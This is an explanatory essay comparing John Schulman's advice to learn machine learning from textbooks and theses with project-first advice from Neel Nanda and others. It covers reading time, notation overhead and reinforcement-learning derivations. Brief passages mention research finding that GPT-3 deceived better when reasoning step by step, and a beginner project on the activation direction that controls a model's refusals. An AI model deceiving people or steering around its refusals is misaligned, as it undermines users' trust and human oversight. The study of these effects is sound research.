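# John Schulman's advice to learn machine learning from textbooks and PhD theses as well as papers

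## What Schulman advised about reading, and why

*An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) is an essay by the American computer scientist John Schulman for people starting a research career in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data or from trial and error. In the last part, Schulman recommends that new researchers keep reading textbooks and PhD theses as well as papers, since, by his account, most students stop reading textbooks when their courses end. Other experienced researchers advise beginners to learn the minimum, start a project and fill the gaps as they appear. People who hope to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, encounter both recommendations and have to decide how to divide their limited time.

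Schulman studied physics at Caltech and, after a short time in neuroscience, earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to a biography from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. His advisor was the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. Schulman is best known for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, an algorithm that improves a program's policy (its rule for choosing actions) in steps of limited size. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which is much simpler to implement and about as reliable. Schulman also co-founded OpenAI, where he led the creation of ChatGPT. He moved to Anthropic in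 2024 and to Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Patel introduced him as the company's chief scientist in September 2026, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

He wrote the guide in December 2017 for the OpenAI Fellows program and posted it on his website in January 2020. The program was a paid six-month apprenticeship for people who wanted to do AI research but had no formal background in it. Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018*, described Fellows who came from genetics, software engineering, physics and theoretical computer science. Each new Fellow would spend two months on a curriculum and a research proposal, then four months on the proposed project with a mentor. Hall (2018), in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018*, reported that all six members of the first cohort had written or contributed to papers, and that OpenAI had released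 part of their curriculum to the public as *Spinning Up in Deep RL*. So the guide's intended readers had both time to study and a project to work on, and Schulman was not asking them to choose between the two.

The guide has three parts, which cover what Schulman calls the keys to success: choosing the right problems, making continual progress on them, and personal development. In the first part, he ranks the choice of problem above technical skill. In the second, on working habits, he describes keeping a daily notebook and reviewing it every week or two, and warns that researchers more often give up on a promising idea too early than stick with it too long. The reading advice makes up most of the third part. He bases all of his advice on his own research and his experience advising others, which at the time covered five years of graduate school and two at OpenAI. He gives no data on how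 other people learned.

### The advice step by step

Schulman begins the third part by conceding that researchers can pick up the background for new problems as each project raises them. But he worries that once they know the basics their daily work calls for, their knowledge is "likely to plateau", because the work no longer requires them to learn new methods. Someone whose projects have only involved simple gradient descent, for instance, has had no reason to learn constrained optimization, and may not recognize a problem that needs it. Schulman therefore wants researchers to regularly set aside time, though he does not say how much, to build general knowledge of machine learning outside their current project.

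Schulman advises researchers early in their careers to divide their study time about evenly between textbooks and papers. He suggests choosing a small set of relevant textbooks and theses and working through them gradually. He also recommends reimplementing the models and algorithms from one's favorite papers, writing the code oneself and comparing the results with the published ones. He says this produces a much deeper understanding than passive reading, and gives quicker feedback than original research because the researcher already knows what performance to expect. A beginner whose version of a published algorithm scores half of what the paper reports knows that something is wrong with the code or the settings. With a new idea, the same poor score might only mean that the idea is bad. Schulman considers researchers ready to go beyond the best current results once they can easily reproduce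 them.

Schulman's even split between books and papers is imprecise. He also tells beginners to spend "a lot of time" on reimplementation, and it is unclear whether those hours come out of the half for papers. If they do, little of that half may be left for reading; otherwise, books take up well under half of all study time. He doesn't say how the proportions should change later in a career.

Besides introductory machine learning textbooks, Schulman recommends books in the reader's own areas of interest. He names two favorites, neither of them about machine learning. *Numerical Optimization*, by Jorge Nocedal and Stephen Wright, covers methods for finding the inputs that make a function as large or as small as possible. *Elements of Information Theory*, by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas, covers the mathematics of measuring, compressing and transmitting information.

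Both subjects appear in his best-known work. At each step, TRPO maximizes an estimate of future reward while keeping the new policy close to the old one. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory for how much one probability distribution differs from another. Schulman and colleagues solved the resulting problem approximately with the conjugate gradient algorithm followed by a line search, two standard tools of numerical optimization, and they cite *Numerical Optimization*. Schulman recalls in the guide that he chose this family of methods partly because he was strong in optimization. His career shows that by recommending foundations he had in mind general tools that a researcher may later apply to a problem the textbook doesn't cover, though one career can't show that reading such books produces such algorithms.

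### The density argument

Schulman's main reason for recommending textbooks is that they are "a much more dense way to absorb knowledge than papers". A conference paper typically contains one main new idea and a background section that he considers too concise to learn anything from. It also has its own notation and terminology, which usually take longer to understand than the idea does. A good textbook collects decades of ideas and presents them in a sensible order, with the same notation throughout.

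The main new idea in Schulman's own PPO paper fits in a few lines. The algorithm compares how likely the new policy is to take an action with how likely the old policy was to take it. If the ratio moves outside a narrow band around 1, say from 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm stops counting further gains. Nearly everything else a newcomer must learn to follow the paper is background. The paper uses the "advantage" of an action from its first equation onward, but its background section doesn't define the term. The TRPO paper defines it as the difference between the expected reward after taking that action and the expected reward from the policy's ordinary behavior in the same situation.

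Several letters in the notation also change meaning from one paper to the other, or within the second, even though Schulman was first author of both and they appeared only two years apart.

| Symbol | In the TRPO paper | In the PPO paper |
|---|---|---|
| r | the reward | the ratio of new to old action probabilities; two pages later, the reward |
| ε | the largest advantage, in absolute size, of any action in any state | how far the band extends on either side of 1, for example 0.2 |
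| δ | the limit on the KL divergence between old and new policy | the same limit; later, the error in a one-step prediction of future reward |

An expert reads past all this without noticing. A beginner may lose an hour to it.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much such overhead could matter. Suppose a reader wants to learn 20 ideas, each of which takes 2 hours to understand wherever it appears. If each idea is in a separate paper, and each paper adds 3 hours of notation and background, the reader needs 20 × (3 + 2) = 100 hours. With a textbook, the reader spends 10 hours getting used to the notation and then 2 hours on each idea, for a total of 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 hours, or half as long.

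More generally, let a be the overhead per paper, b the time per idea, A the one-time overhead of the book, and N the number of ideas. Papers take N(a + b) hours and the book takes A + Nb, so the book is faster whenever Na is greater than A. In the example, that happens from the fourth idea on. As N grows, the ratio of the papers' reading time to the book's approaches 1 + a/b. Schulman says that notation and terminology usually take more time than the idea, which means that a is usually greater than b. If he is right, a long enough book is usually more than twice as fast as the equivalent papers.

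The result depends on the reader paying the full overhead a for every paper. Suppose instead that all 20 papers come from one narrow subfield, and that the overhead falls from 3 hours to half an hour after the first paper. The papers now take 3 + 19 × 0.5 + 20 × 2 = 52.5 hours, and the book's lead almost disappears. The TRPO and PPO papers fall between these two cases. Someone who reads the PPO paper after the TRPO paper has to relearn r and ε, but already knows what a policy, an advantage and a KL divergence are, and the symbols for those stay much the same. Papers from different groups will usually share less than these two, which have the same first author. The density argument is therefore strongest for someone entering a field or reading across several, and weakest for someone who has already read a dozen papers on one topic.

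Density also includes ideas that the reader absorbs but never uses. Someone who works through the whole book but needs only 5 of its 20 ideas spends 10 hours on each useful one, compared with 5 hours each for five well-chosen papers. If the chapters can stand alone, reading only the relevant ones takes 10 + 5 × 2 = 20 hours, compared with 25 for the papers. But a newcomer often can't tell which five papers to read, or in what order. A good textbook's author has already made those choices, and the calculation leaves out that benefit.

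### Which parts of a thesis to read

Schulman says a PhD thesis in machine learning usually has three parts: introductory and background material, several papers the author has already published at conferences, and a conclusion with an outlook. He repeats the joke that you only have to "staple together" your papers to write one. He expects readers to gain most from the first and last parts, where an expert gives a unified view of the field's past and future.

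The middle of a thesis is worth less mainly because its material is available elsewhere. For example, the third chapter of Schulman's own 2016 thesis, *Optimizing Expectations*, deals with how to make sure that each update improves the policy. The TRPO paper covered that subject the year before, so anyone who has read it has already seen the central material. The thesis abstract, however, presents all of reinforcement learning as a single optimization problem, in which the goal is to find the policy parameters that maximize expected total reward. A thesis introduction has much more room than a conference paper to develop a view that broad, and its author has just spent several years on the subject.

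Schulman adds that a recent thesis is often the best place to find a literature review of an active field, which makes theses useful where no textbook exists yet. He thinks older theses are also worth reading for the occasional insight.

### What the guide says about papers

Schulman writes that textbooks and theses build foundations, but that a researcher will "also need to read a lot of papers" to reach the frontier. His complaint about papers is only that they are an inefficient place to learn background. His advice is often shortened to "read textbooks, not arXiv", after the public server where researchers post papers, usually before or without peer review, but the guide doesn't say this or mention arXiv.

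Schulman wants researchers to keep up with the less exceptional work in their field as well as the famous papers, by reading or skimming new papers with a critical eye. They may notice that many recent papers get good results from the same new technique, and decide to investigate it. Over time, they also see which ideas other people build on and which ones get forgotten. Textbooks can't show this, because their authors have already left out most of the ideas that led nowhere.

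Schulman also thinks people acquire research taste, the ability to judge which problems are worth working on, by watching ideas succeed and fail. In the first part of the guide he lists several ways to speed this up, and the first is to read many papers and assess them critically, if possible in discussion with people who know the subject better. The others are joining a group that works on similar topics, asking experienced researchers what to work on, and reflecting on what makes research useful. The list doesn't include textbooks, so a reader who gave up papers for them would be neglecting an ability he considers more important than technical skill.

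Schulman distinguishes two ways of choosing a research project. In idea-driven research, a person follows some part of the literature, reads a paper that shows how to do X, and thinks of a way to do X better. In goal-driven research, a person picks a new capability to achieve and works on whatever problems stand in the way, aiming to "make X work for the first time". He recommends goal-driven research for most people. Researchers around the world read the same literature and arrive at similar ideas, so someone who takes projects from recent papers runs a high risk of duplicating work or of seeing another group publish first.

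His example is the second half of his own doctorate, when he wanted to get a simulated 3D robot to learn to run from scratch. DeepMind had just shown that deep Q-learning could learn to play Atari video games, and many researchers turned to improving it. Schulman had already tried Q-learning and decided that it did not suit locomotion. He stayed with a different family of methods, policy gradients, and that work led to TRPO and later to PPO. This is a single case, told by the person who succeeded, and the guide doesn't describe anyone who held to a goal and failed.

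Schulman never says that books provide the perspective needed for original ideas, although this warning and his reading advice together could suggest it. He does write that breakthroughs in idea-driven research take an exceptionally deep understanding of the subject and a perspective unlike everyone else's. But in his account, the goal sets a researcher apart, and even goal-driven work begins with papers, because the researcher tests a variety of existing methods from the literature before developing new ones that improve on them.

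## The case for foundations first, and how readers apply it

Schulman defends textbooks mainly as an efficient way to learn. Others who hold the foundations-first view, that researchers should keep studying beyond what their current project needs, treat deep knowledge as the source of good ideas. Patrick Kidger argues in *Just know stuff* (2023), an essay for doctoral students in machine learning, that technical depth is how people get new ideas and recognize bad ones. Suppose a student wants to build a project on a method that raised a model's score on a 50-question test from 40 correct answers to 41. Anyone who knows basic statistics can work out that the standard error of such a score is nearly 6 percentage points, so the 2-point gain could easily be luck. A student who works this out before starting can avoid spending weeks on a method that may not help.

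Heinonen (2025), who supervises doctoral students at Aalto University in Finland, includes Kidger's essay and Schulman's guide in a short list of advice to read. He divides machine learning into understanding, communicating and implementing, in that order of importance, and expects time spent on understanding to reduce the time spent on code. He recommends reading textbooks cover to cover. He observes that most scientists know one thing very well, such as Bayesian statistics or differential geometry, and apply it everywhere, much as Schulman did with optimization. He also wants students who are stuck to keep reading, because he believes someone in some field has already solved their problem.

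Heinonen's *Advice for machine learning PhD students* (2023) put reading first and coding last, and predicted that students' equations would be remembered but their code would be forgotten. By 2025 he had dropped that prediction and thought nobody could get through a PhD any more without being a proficient engineer, but he still advised students to read textbooks cover to cover.

Even so, Heinonen gives books the smaller part of reading time. He asks students to spend at least 20% of their working time reading, or about 200 days of a PhD that he counts as about 1,000 working days. He also expects them to read hundreds of papers. If a student reads 300 at half a day each, 50 days remain for textbooks. Heinonen bases this advice on his own doctorate and the students he has supervised. Like Schulman's advice, it rests on an experienced person's judgment, with no comparison group.

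### What readers take from Schulman's guide

Researchers often share the guide. Jason Wei, in *Practicing AI research*, names Schulman among four writers whose advice he considers better than his own, and *Meta-Research*, another researcher's page of links, includes the guide. A link doesn't show which part of the guide the researcher used. *Personal Research Goals* (2020) is more specific. In it, Gordon is grateful mainly for the distinction between idea-driven and goal-driven research, which took Gordon a year and a half of a PhD to figure out, and doesn't mention textbooks. Ishan Mukherjee has also endorsed the guide's case for goal-driven research. Mukherjee keeps a list of books to study, *What I'd like to know*, but it draws on other people's recommendations, including those of the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

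Other readers kept the reading advice. A Korean blogger's digest of Schulman's guide, from April 2021, includes the passages on textbooks, theses and reimplementation. It leaves out the paragraph on skimming less exceptional new papers, so its version of the advice is slightly more bookish than the original. *How to create loops for AI Research*, a newsletter digest of several such essays, starts with the choice of problems and covers textbooks and theses much later, under the heading "Read old things". These are only the few readers who happened to write about the guide, so their accounts can't show what most readers do with it.

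A writer identified only as Vivek argues in the newsletter that people with the same reading lists end up with the same ideas, and that old material is therefore undervalued. Schulman doesn't make this argument, and it supports reading obscure old papers better than it supports reading standard textbooks. Heinonen's list and MIT's *Primary textbooks*, the book list for a graduate machine learning course, both recommend Murphy, Bishop, Hastie and colleagues, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. Working through all four may be well worth it, but it won't give a student unusual ideas, because many other students know the same material.

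### Book lists for alignment theory

How much of this foundation an alignment researcher needs depends on the kind of work. According to *ML Safety Research Advice*, a guide to empirical careers, experiments on models take little mathematics and theory takes more. Alignment theory relies mainly on mathematics and conceptual argument, and it has several study lists based on books. Nothing suggests that these lists derive from Schulman's guide, and the oldest predates it.

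The research guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pointed readers to the books and papers that would bring them to the cutting edge of each area. MIRI described its research at the time as closer to pure mathematics than to software engineering or practical machine learning, and it wanted to understand reliable reasoning in simplified settings first. An early version of the guide suggested that the shortest path to a job there was probably to study the materials and then attend a few workshops. According to *MIRI research guide*, a LessWrong discussion of a revised list, the revision replaced three textbooks with one on computability and logic and dropped the recommendations on machine learning, algorithms and numerical analysis.

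Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning theoretic agenda reading list* serves a single research program, which seeks a mathematical theory of learning agents that could support proofs about AI safety. It starts with general mathematics and theoretical computer science, including computational complexity, probability, functional analysis and category theory, then moves to books on the theory of AI and finally to six research papers on reinforcement learning theory. Kosoy mostly recommends selected chapters rather than whole books, such as chapter 17 of one and chapters 1, 2, 5 and 10 of another. Kosoy published the list because more and more people were asking for it, but warned that some entries might not be the best sources and that Kosoy hadn't read all of them cover to cover. Kosoy still uses it with scholars in MATS, a mentored research program through which many people enter AI safety, and recorded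 *Video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda* to accompany it for the Winter 2024 group.

Wentworth's *Study Guide* is the most ambitious of the three. It covers programming, physics, economics, biology, control theory and much else, for students who hope to work on "technical problems we don't understand". Wentworth reasons that if a field's existing tools were enough for such a problem, somebody would already understand it. The missing tools must come from elsewhere, and nobody knows in advance from where, so a researcher should learn many of them. Depth matters less, because students learn from their first encounter with a subject what questions it can answer and what to look up later. Wentworth suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying every new tool on one of them.

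Wentworth's program differs from Schulman's approach of working gradually through a small set of books. It also takes more work than "breadth over depth" suggests. For linear algebra alone, Wentworth used three textbooks and two courses, followed by two more courses on linear systems. Of these, he strongly recommends only one set of lectures. He warns that the program isn't for anyone who already struggles with a normal course load.

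The lists disagree about particular books as well. Wentworth recommends numerical algorithms and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, both of which MIRI had removed. Cover and Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory*, one of Schulman's two favorites, is on Kosoy's list mainly for its second chapter. Wentworth uses it as a reference, chiefly for betting and investment. He explains such differences by saying that alignment researchers' advice on how to enter the field varies wildly and usually matches the path each of them took. That applies to Schulman and Heinonen too. People who studied a lot and succeeded can report that the study was useful, but they don't know how they would have done without it.

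Learners seem to choose what they like from the lists. One, who had a grant for six months of self-study in alignment, picked whatever mathematics sounded interesting from the MIRI and Wentworth guides. This learner found it hard to get motivated for topology on its own, so chose a book that teaches it together with category theory, and preferred a different book on type theory to the one MIRI recommended. The learner found a collection of short online articles the most effective way to grasp quickly why alignment is difficult. The alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) kept closer to the MIRI list in *Becoming Stronger*, reviewing one textbook after another, from set theory to statistics and analysis. Turner later came to doubt the value of studying prerequisites.

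Beginners may gain more from a book's order than experienced readers do. In *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, a participant in a six-week introductory course describes expecting a wide variety of readings. The course instead used one book throughout, and the participant found that each discussion could build on earlier chapters. This is one favorable review, but it fits Schulman's point about putting ideas in the proper order.

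### A sample week

The timetable below is an illustration, since Schulman doesn't give one. It is for someone with ten hours a week and an interest in reinforcement learning. Its textbook, Kevin Murphy's *Probabilistic Machine Learning: An Introduction* (2022), comes from the MIT list.

| Half | Task | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and theses | Murphy's textbook, with exercises | 3.5 |
| Textbooks and theses | Opening chapters and conclusion of Schulman's thesis | 1.5 |
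| Papers | Reimplementing Schulman's 2015 paper on generalized advantage estimation | 3.5 |
| Papers | Skimming new papers, and reading one of them critically | 1.5 |

Generalized advantage estimation reduces the noise in the signal a program learns from. The paper suits a beginner because the fourth chapter of *Optimizing Expectations*, on the same work, includes learning curves for cart-pole, a small simulation in which the program balances a pole on a moving cart. The second chapter gives step-by-step pseudocode for a simpler algorithm, so the reader can get that working first, add the new technique, and compare the resulting curves with Schulman's. *ML Safety Research Advice* recommends spending up to 15 minutes skimming a paper, so ninety minutes is enough for six.

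The table includes coding in the time spent on papers. If coding is counted separately from the even split, books and papers get three and a quarter hours each. Morris (2026) insists in *Zen and the Art of Machine Learning Research* that reading and building only work together, and both versions of the week include some of each.

### How to read one thesis

The first two chapters and the conclusion of *Optimizing Expectations* fill 20 of the 86 pages before the bibliography. In the first chapter, Schulman describes how the field developed before he joined it. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program built on a neural network, matched top human players in the early 1990s, but the combination of reinforcement learning and neural networks remained obscure for the next two decades. When he began in 2013, none of the field's textbooks covered it much. Deep learning had just achieved its first great successes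 in speech and image recognition, and he became convinced that reinforcement learning would be next.

The chapter then sorts algorithms into two groups. The first adjusts the policy directly. Some methods in this group change the policy's parameters at random and keep the changes that work, which is simple but scales badly. Policy gradient methods estimate which direction of change would improve the policy. They can handle far larger networks but do poorly on behavior that unfolds over a long time. The second group, which includes Q-learning, learns to predict future reward. In Schulman's assessment, its neural-network methods tend to need less data when they work, but they hadn't worked across as wide a range of tasks. The TRPO paper gives a similar but shorter classification in its opening paragraph.

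Schulman also names two difficulties with policy gradients. The gradient estimates are noisy, because the program has no model of its environment, and the data change whenever the policy does. TRPO, in chapter 3, addresses the changing data, and generalized advantage estimation, in chapter 4, addresses the noise. Someone who reads the corresponding papers months apart could easily miss that they address two parts of the same problem.

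Chapter 2 derives the policy gradient from ordinary calculus. Let p(x) be the probability of an outcome x, which depends on the policy's parameters, and let f(x) be the reward for that outcome. The derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, so the gradient of the average reward (written ∇E[f(x)], where E stands for an average) is itself an average:

∇E[f(x)] = E[f(x) ∇log p(x)]

A program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling x and averaging. In reinforcement learning, x is a whole episode, and its probability is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms then drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's parameters, so the program can improve the policy without knowing how the environment works.

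Next, Schulman shows that one can subtract from the reward a "baseline", roughly the reward expected in that situation, without changing the average estimate. In an invented example, a policy chooses A or B with equal probability, and A earns 11 points while B earns 9. If the policy's one parameter is the log-odds of choosing A, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, trying A gives an estimate of 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, and trying B gives −0.5 × 9 = −4.5. Their average, 0.5, is correct, but each estimate is far off. With a baseline of 10, A gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and B gives −0.5 × −1 = 0.5, so both estimates are correct.

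*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) covers gradients of this kind in a much more general form, for problems across machine learning. The paper became chapter 5 of the thesis. Schulman works through the special case in chapter 2 because, he says, a concrete setting is easier to understand. Someone who starts with the paper sees the general formalism before the special case.

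The middle chapters still read like separate papers. Chapter 3 sets up the problem differently from chapter 2, and a passage in chapter 5 refers to "the rest of the paper". These chapters lack the consistent notation of a textbook.

In the conclusion of his thesis, Schulman lists five frontiers: representations that serve both prediction and control, behavior organized over several timescales, exploration, learned models of the environment, and finer assignment of credit for rewards. He reports that policy gradient methods settled on mediocre policies many times during his experiments, and that traditional methods had fundamental trouble with behaviors longer than 100 to 1,000 steps. To illustrate the credit problem, he notes that nothing a tennis player does after hitting a serve can affect where the ball lands, yet none of his algorithms could infer this. The list is now ten years old,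 so a reader can take one frontier, trace what later researchers did with it, and see how well an expert's sense of the important problems held up. The seventh episode of The Thesis Review, a podcast about PhD theses, covers Schulman's thesis.

### What goes wrong with textbook study

Setting aside five hours a week doesn't guarantee that a reader will remember the material. *(Trying To) Study Textbooks Effectively*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a student's year of experiments with study methods, mostly on biochemistry. The student started with a memory palace, a technique that links facts to places in an imagined building. It was fun, but it couldn't hold enough technical detail and didn't help with the final exam. The student then tried speed reading and developed a habit of skimming that lasted long after giving up the technique. The student also gave up flashcards after simulating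 how much reviewing a whole textbook would require over the long term.

Taking elaborate notes was the student's most misleading method, because it looked like progress. The student developed a shorthand for causes, sequences and structures, and applied it to the textbook and every homework problem. The notes were a good reference, and gathering formulas and planning before solving a problem improved accuracy. But after carefully recording a biochemical process, the student had "virtually no ability to describe even the basics" without looking at the notes. The student had focused on translating the text into shorthand, and reading had become drudgery.

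Finally, the student read a chapter without notes or cards, trying to picture everything in it, and then did the homework without trouble. One good chapter is weak evidence for a method, especially after a year of practice with other methods, and the student still thought flashcards and notes could be useful alongside it. Picturing things may suit molecules better than mathematics. A commenter found that it helped little with an equation such as Schrödinger's, and preferred to stop after each section and predict the next step, which shows at once which parts of the argument are still unclear.

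Another commenter studies one textbook at a time for ten days, 10 to 12 hours a day, doing almost nothing else. That is at least 100 hours per book, which would take more than half a year at the sample timetable's three and a half hours a week. The commenter reports forgetting many of the details but remembering the overall structure.

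## The case for starting with projects

Neel Nanda runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors scholars in MATS. In a guide to entering mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network's internal workings produce its behavior, he tells beginners to learn the minimum as fast as they can and do the rest of their learning through research. The guide, which he updated in September 2025, allows 200 hours for all the basics. A reader who spends 100 hours on one textbook has used half of that time.

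### Nanda's three stages

Nanda limits the first stage to a month at most, or about 200 working hours, and accepts that part-time learners will need longer. He assumes they know some Python and introductory machine learning. Beginners learn to think fluently in vectors and matrices, and pick up the basics of probability, information theory, optimization and vector calculus. He advises against studying other mathematics except for fun. Beginners also write a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and learn four core techniques for examining a model's internals. They may look things up or ask an AI model for help with the code, as long as they can explain each technique correctly.

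One of his exercises gives an idea of the level. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and runs them all through GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model. At a middle layer, the network represents its input as lists of numbers called activations. The learner averages these for each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(happy activations) − mean(sad activations)

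While the model responds to new prompts, the learner replaces its activations h with h + cv, where the number c sets how strongly v is applied. Another language model then rates how happy the responses sound. If v represents something like happiness, the ratings go up. The mathematics is only averaging and adding vectors, but Nanda warns that the result depends heavily on c, so the learner has to try several values.

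The second stage is two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. One suggested project is to take the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, and test it on a model the original researchers didn't study. A learner who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends may pick another problem. After each project, the learner spends at least an hour reviewing what worked and what didn't.

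Learners then move on to sprints of one to two weeks, in which they start to develop their own ideas and write up their results. At the end of each sprint they drop the project unless it is going very well. Nanda expects a beginner's first projects to be badly chosen, so little is lost by dropping one. Schulman, though, warns against giving up too early. He wants researchers to find, when they look back over several months, that most of their time went into projects that produced something, such as a paper or a blog post. Nanda also warns against changing ideas so often that one never learns how to get unstuck, and he expects the sprints to lead eventually to a longer project.

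Nanda wants people to start early mainly because a project shows them which gaps in their knowledge matter. Someone whose model produces nonsense when c is too large has a reason to find out how large activations normally are. A linear algebra course also covers the length of a vector, but the student can't tell whether that lesson will matter more than the next one.

The weakness of this argument is that people only fill the gaps they notice, and the plateau that worries Schulman comes from gaps that can go unnoticed for years. Nanda partly answers this by saying that a good mentor points out skills the learner didn't know existed, but people working alone don't have that help. His one-month limit doesn't conflict with Schulman's worry, though, because it applies only to the start of a career. The OpenAI Fellows began their main project after two months, and Nanda's learners begin about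 a month sooner.

Schulman warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code, which he considers a common mistake among academic types. The same objection applies to spending months on textbooks. He recommends putting very little effort into most papers and a lot into a few. Beginners should read at least one paper in full, write a summary of it, and be able to explain what problem it was meant to solve.

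One learner who published notes on following the guide combined the two approaches. The learner copied out Nanda's warning not to just read things, then began with chapter 12 of the textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, which covers transformers. The learner called an Anthropic paper on the mathematics of transformers, which Nanda also recommends, "too complicated for me right now", but did code a small transformer from Nanda's template. One chapter takes up little of a 200-hour month, and it explains the background at length, which Schulman complains that papers don't do. The notes end with a list of techniques to learn, so it's unclear whether the learner went on to a project.

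### Learning the fastest skills first

Nanda also sorts research skills by how soon a person finds out whether they did well, and advises learning the fastest ones first.

| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
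| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a project |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Suppose a beginner runs ten small experiments a day, and it takes three months to learn whether a project was worth choosing. The beginner would see 200 experimental results in a month of 20 working days, but the outcomes of only four project choices in a year. Because feedback on project choices is so slow, Nanda tells beginners not to worry about research taste at first and to borrow project ideas by extending a published paper or asking a mentor.

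This is a good argument for practice, but not against textbooks. Exercises with printed solutions also give feedback within minutes, and Schulman recommends reimplementation partly because the feedback is quick. Nanda's short projects are meant to teach people to run experiments whose results nobody knows, which textbook exercises can't do.

Nanda himself recommends reading for the slowest skill to learn. His essay *My research process* suggests getting more data on which ideas work from a mentor, whose answers the student tries to predict before hearing them, or from published papers. In the 2025 guide, he suggests reading a paper's introduction, predicting its methods and main results, and then comparing. Fifty such predictions at an hour each would take 50 hours, while fifty month-long projects would take more than four years.

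As evidence that people can start quickly, Nanda reports that MATS scholars who were new to the field have often published a paper at a top conference within a few months. But those scholars had passed a selection process and checked in with a mentor every week, so their success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do alone. Nanda has no PhD and thinks his career would have gone far worse if he had tried to get one. Like the advisers who recommend years of study, he recommends something close to his own path, though he adds that there isn't one correct way to learn research.

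Jay Bailey, a software engineer, tried both study and projects, with mixed results. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, written around the start of 2024, Bailey says that spending a lot of time at MATS on improving at mathematics was counterproductive for someone whose strength was engineering. The high point was a project of one or two days in which Bailey and another scholar found that GPT-3 became better at deception when it reasoned step by step.

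Bailey later moved into mechanistic interpretability with the help of Nanda's earlier materials, while working through the textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*. The book was far more rigorous than necessary, but it gave Bailey a thorough understanding of concepts the field depends on, such as what a basis is. An earlier guide by Nanda and Smith had listed two ways to learn linear algebra, this book and a series of videos, but Nanda's 2025 guide recommends only the videos.

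Things went well until a two-week research sprint, part of an application to work with Nanda. Bailey struggled to keep up with a teammate, didn't know how to continue alone, and gave up. Bailey concluded from those two weeks that this kind of research was a poor fit, something the textbook couldn't have shown. By then, Bailey had already accepted six months of funding for another interpretability project. Bailey eventually took a job with the British government's AI safety task force.

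### Little mathematics and many experiments

Gabe M's *ML Safety Research Advice*, published in July 2024, applies similar reasoning to empirical alignment research in general. Gabe M recommends one or two classes on the fundamentals, followed by many manageable projects with talented collaborators or a mentor who has time to meet. For people in a hurry, Gabe M suggests 12 hours of preparation, with five on the general idea of machine learning, three on how networks learn from their errors, and four on transformers and language models. "Beware of studying too much," Gabe M writes, because it is easy to keep taking classes, and people learn many more practical skills from real projects.

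One reason to start with projects is that, according to Gabe M, empirical machine learning now depends less on principled understanding than on testing many ideas quickly, and fancy new methods often fail. If a researcher can't predict which idea will work, testing ideas quickly is more useful than better theory. An acquaintance of Gabe M's said the mathematics needed for deep learning was the first chapter of a calculus textbook and five pages of linear algebra. Gabe M's own list is longer and includes basic probability, partial derivatives, the chain rule, matrix inverses and eigenvectors. It is still only a small part of the mathematics on reading lists for alignment theory.

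Gabe M also estimates that more than 99% of papers won't last, and that most will stop mattering within months. Someone who holds the foundations-first view could use the same figure to argue for textbooks, whose authors have had time to see which results lasted. Gabe M instead concludes that readers should filter hard and read quickly. The guide recommends skimming at least one new paper a day, because much of the difficulty of a modern paper comes from unexplained context, which readers pick up over time.

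Nanda's account of his own field gives some support to learning from textbooks. He lists several lines of interpretability research that were popular for a year or so and then reached their limits, and says newcomers often start on one that is already old. One of the few interpretability techniques with a real use in leading AI systems is the linear probe, which Nanda finds slightly embarrassing because it is a decade old. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to decide, for example, whether a user is trying to make a biological weapon. Introductory machine learning textbooks cover linear classifiers of this kind, so someone who had learned that chapter well would have been ready to use a probe without reading any of the fashionable papers.

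Gabe M's advice about code has changed the most since 2024. Gabe M expected engineering skills to matter less as AI systems got better at programming, and described a friend without a computer science degree who did very well at MATS in 2023 by having GPT-4 write most of the code for experiments. By September 2025, Nanda thought it was a mistake not to make language models a core part of coding. He had noticed a striking improvement in his MATS scholars over six months, and credited much of it to better language models.

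Gabe M conceded that even when AI writes the code, basic knowledge of deep learning helps a researcher make sound decisions about which experiments to run. That point is now more important. Better coding tools make a first project easier, which is a reason to start sooner, but they also do much of the writing and debugging that beginners used to learn from a first project. The choices left to the beginner depend more on understanding. Nanda suggests that people learning a new library write the code themselves first and turn to a model only when stuck.

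### Study as a way to avoid harder work

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Alex Turner writes that he worked through his many textbooks partly for the wrong reasons. He wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, alignment researchers who knew a great deal about many subjects. He studied analysis, geometry and topology because he wanted the answers, but also because he felt obliged to match their knowledge. He considers this effort to catch up a mistake. He also admits that he found a clear list of prerequisites comforting and would have felt lost without one.

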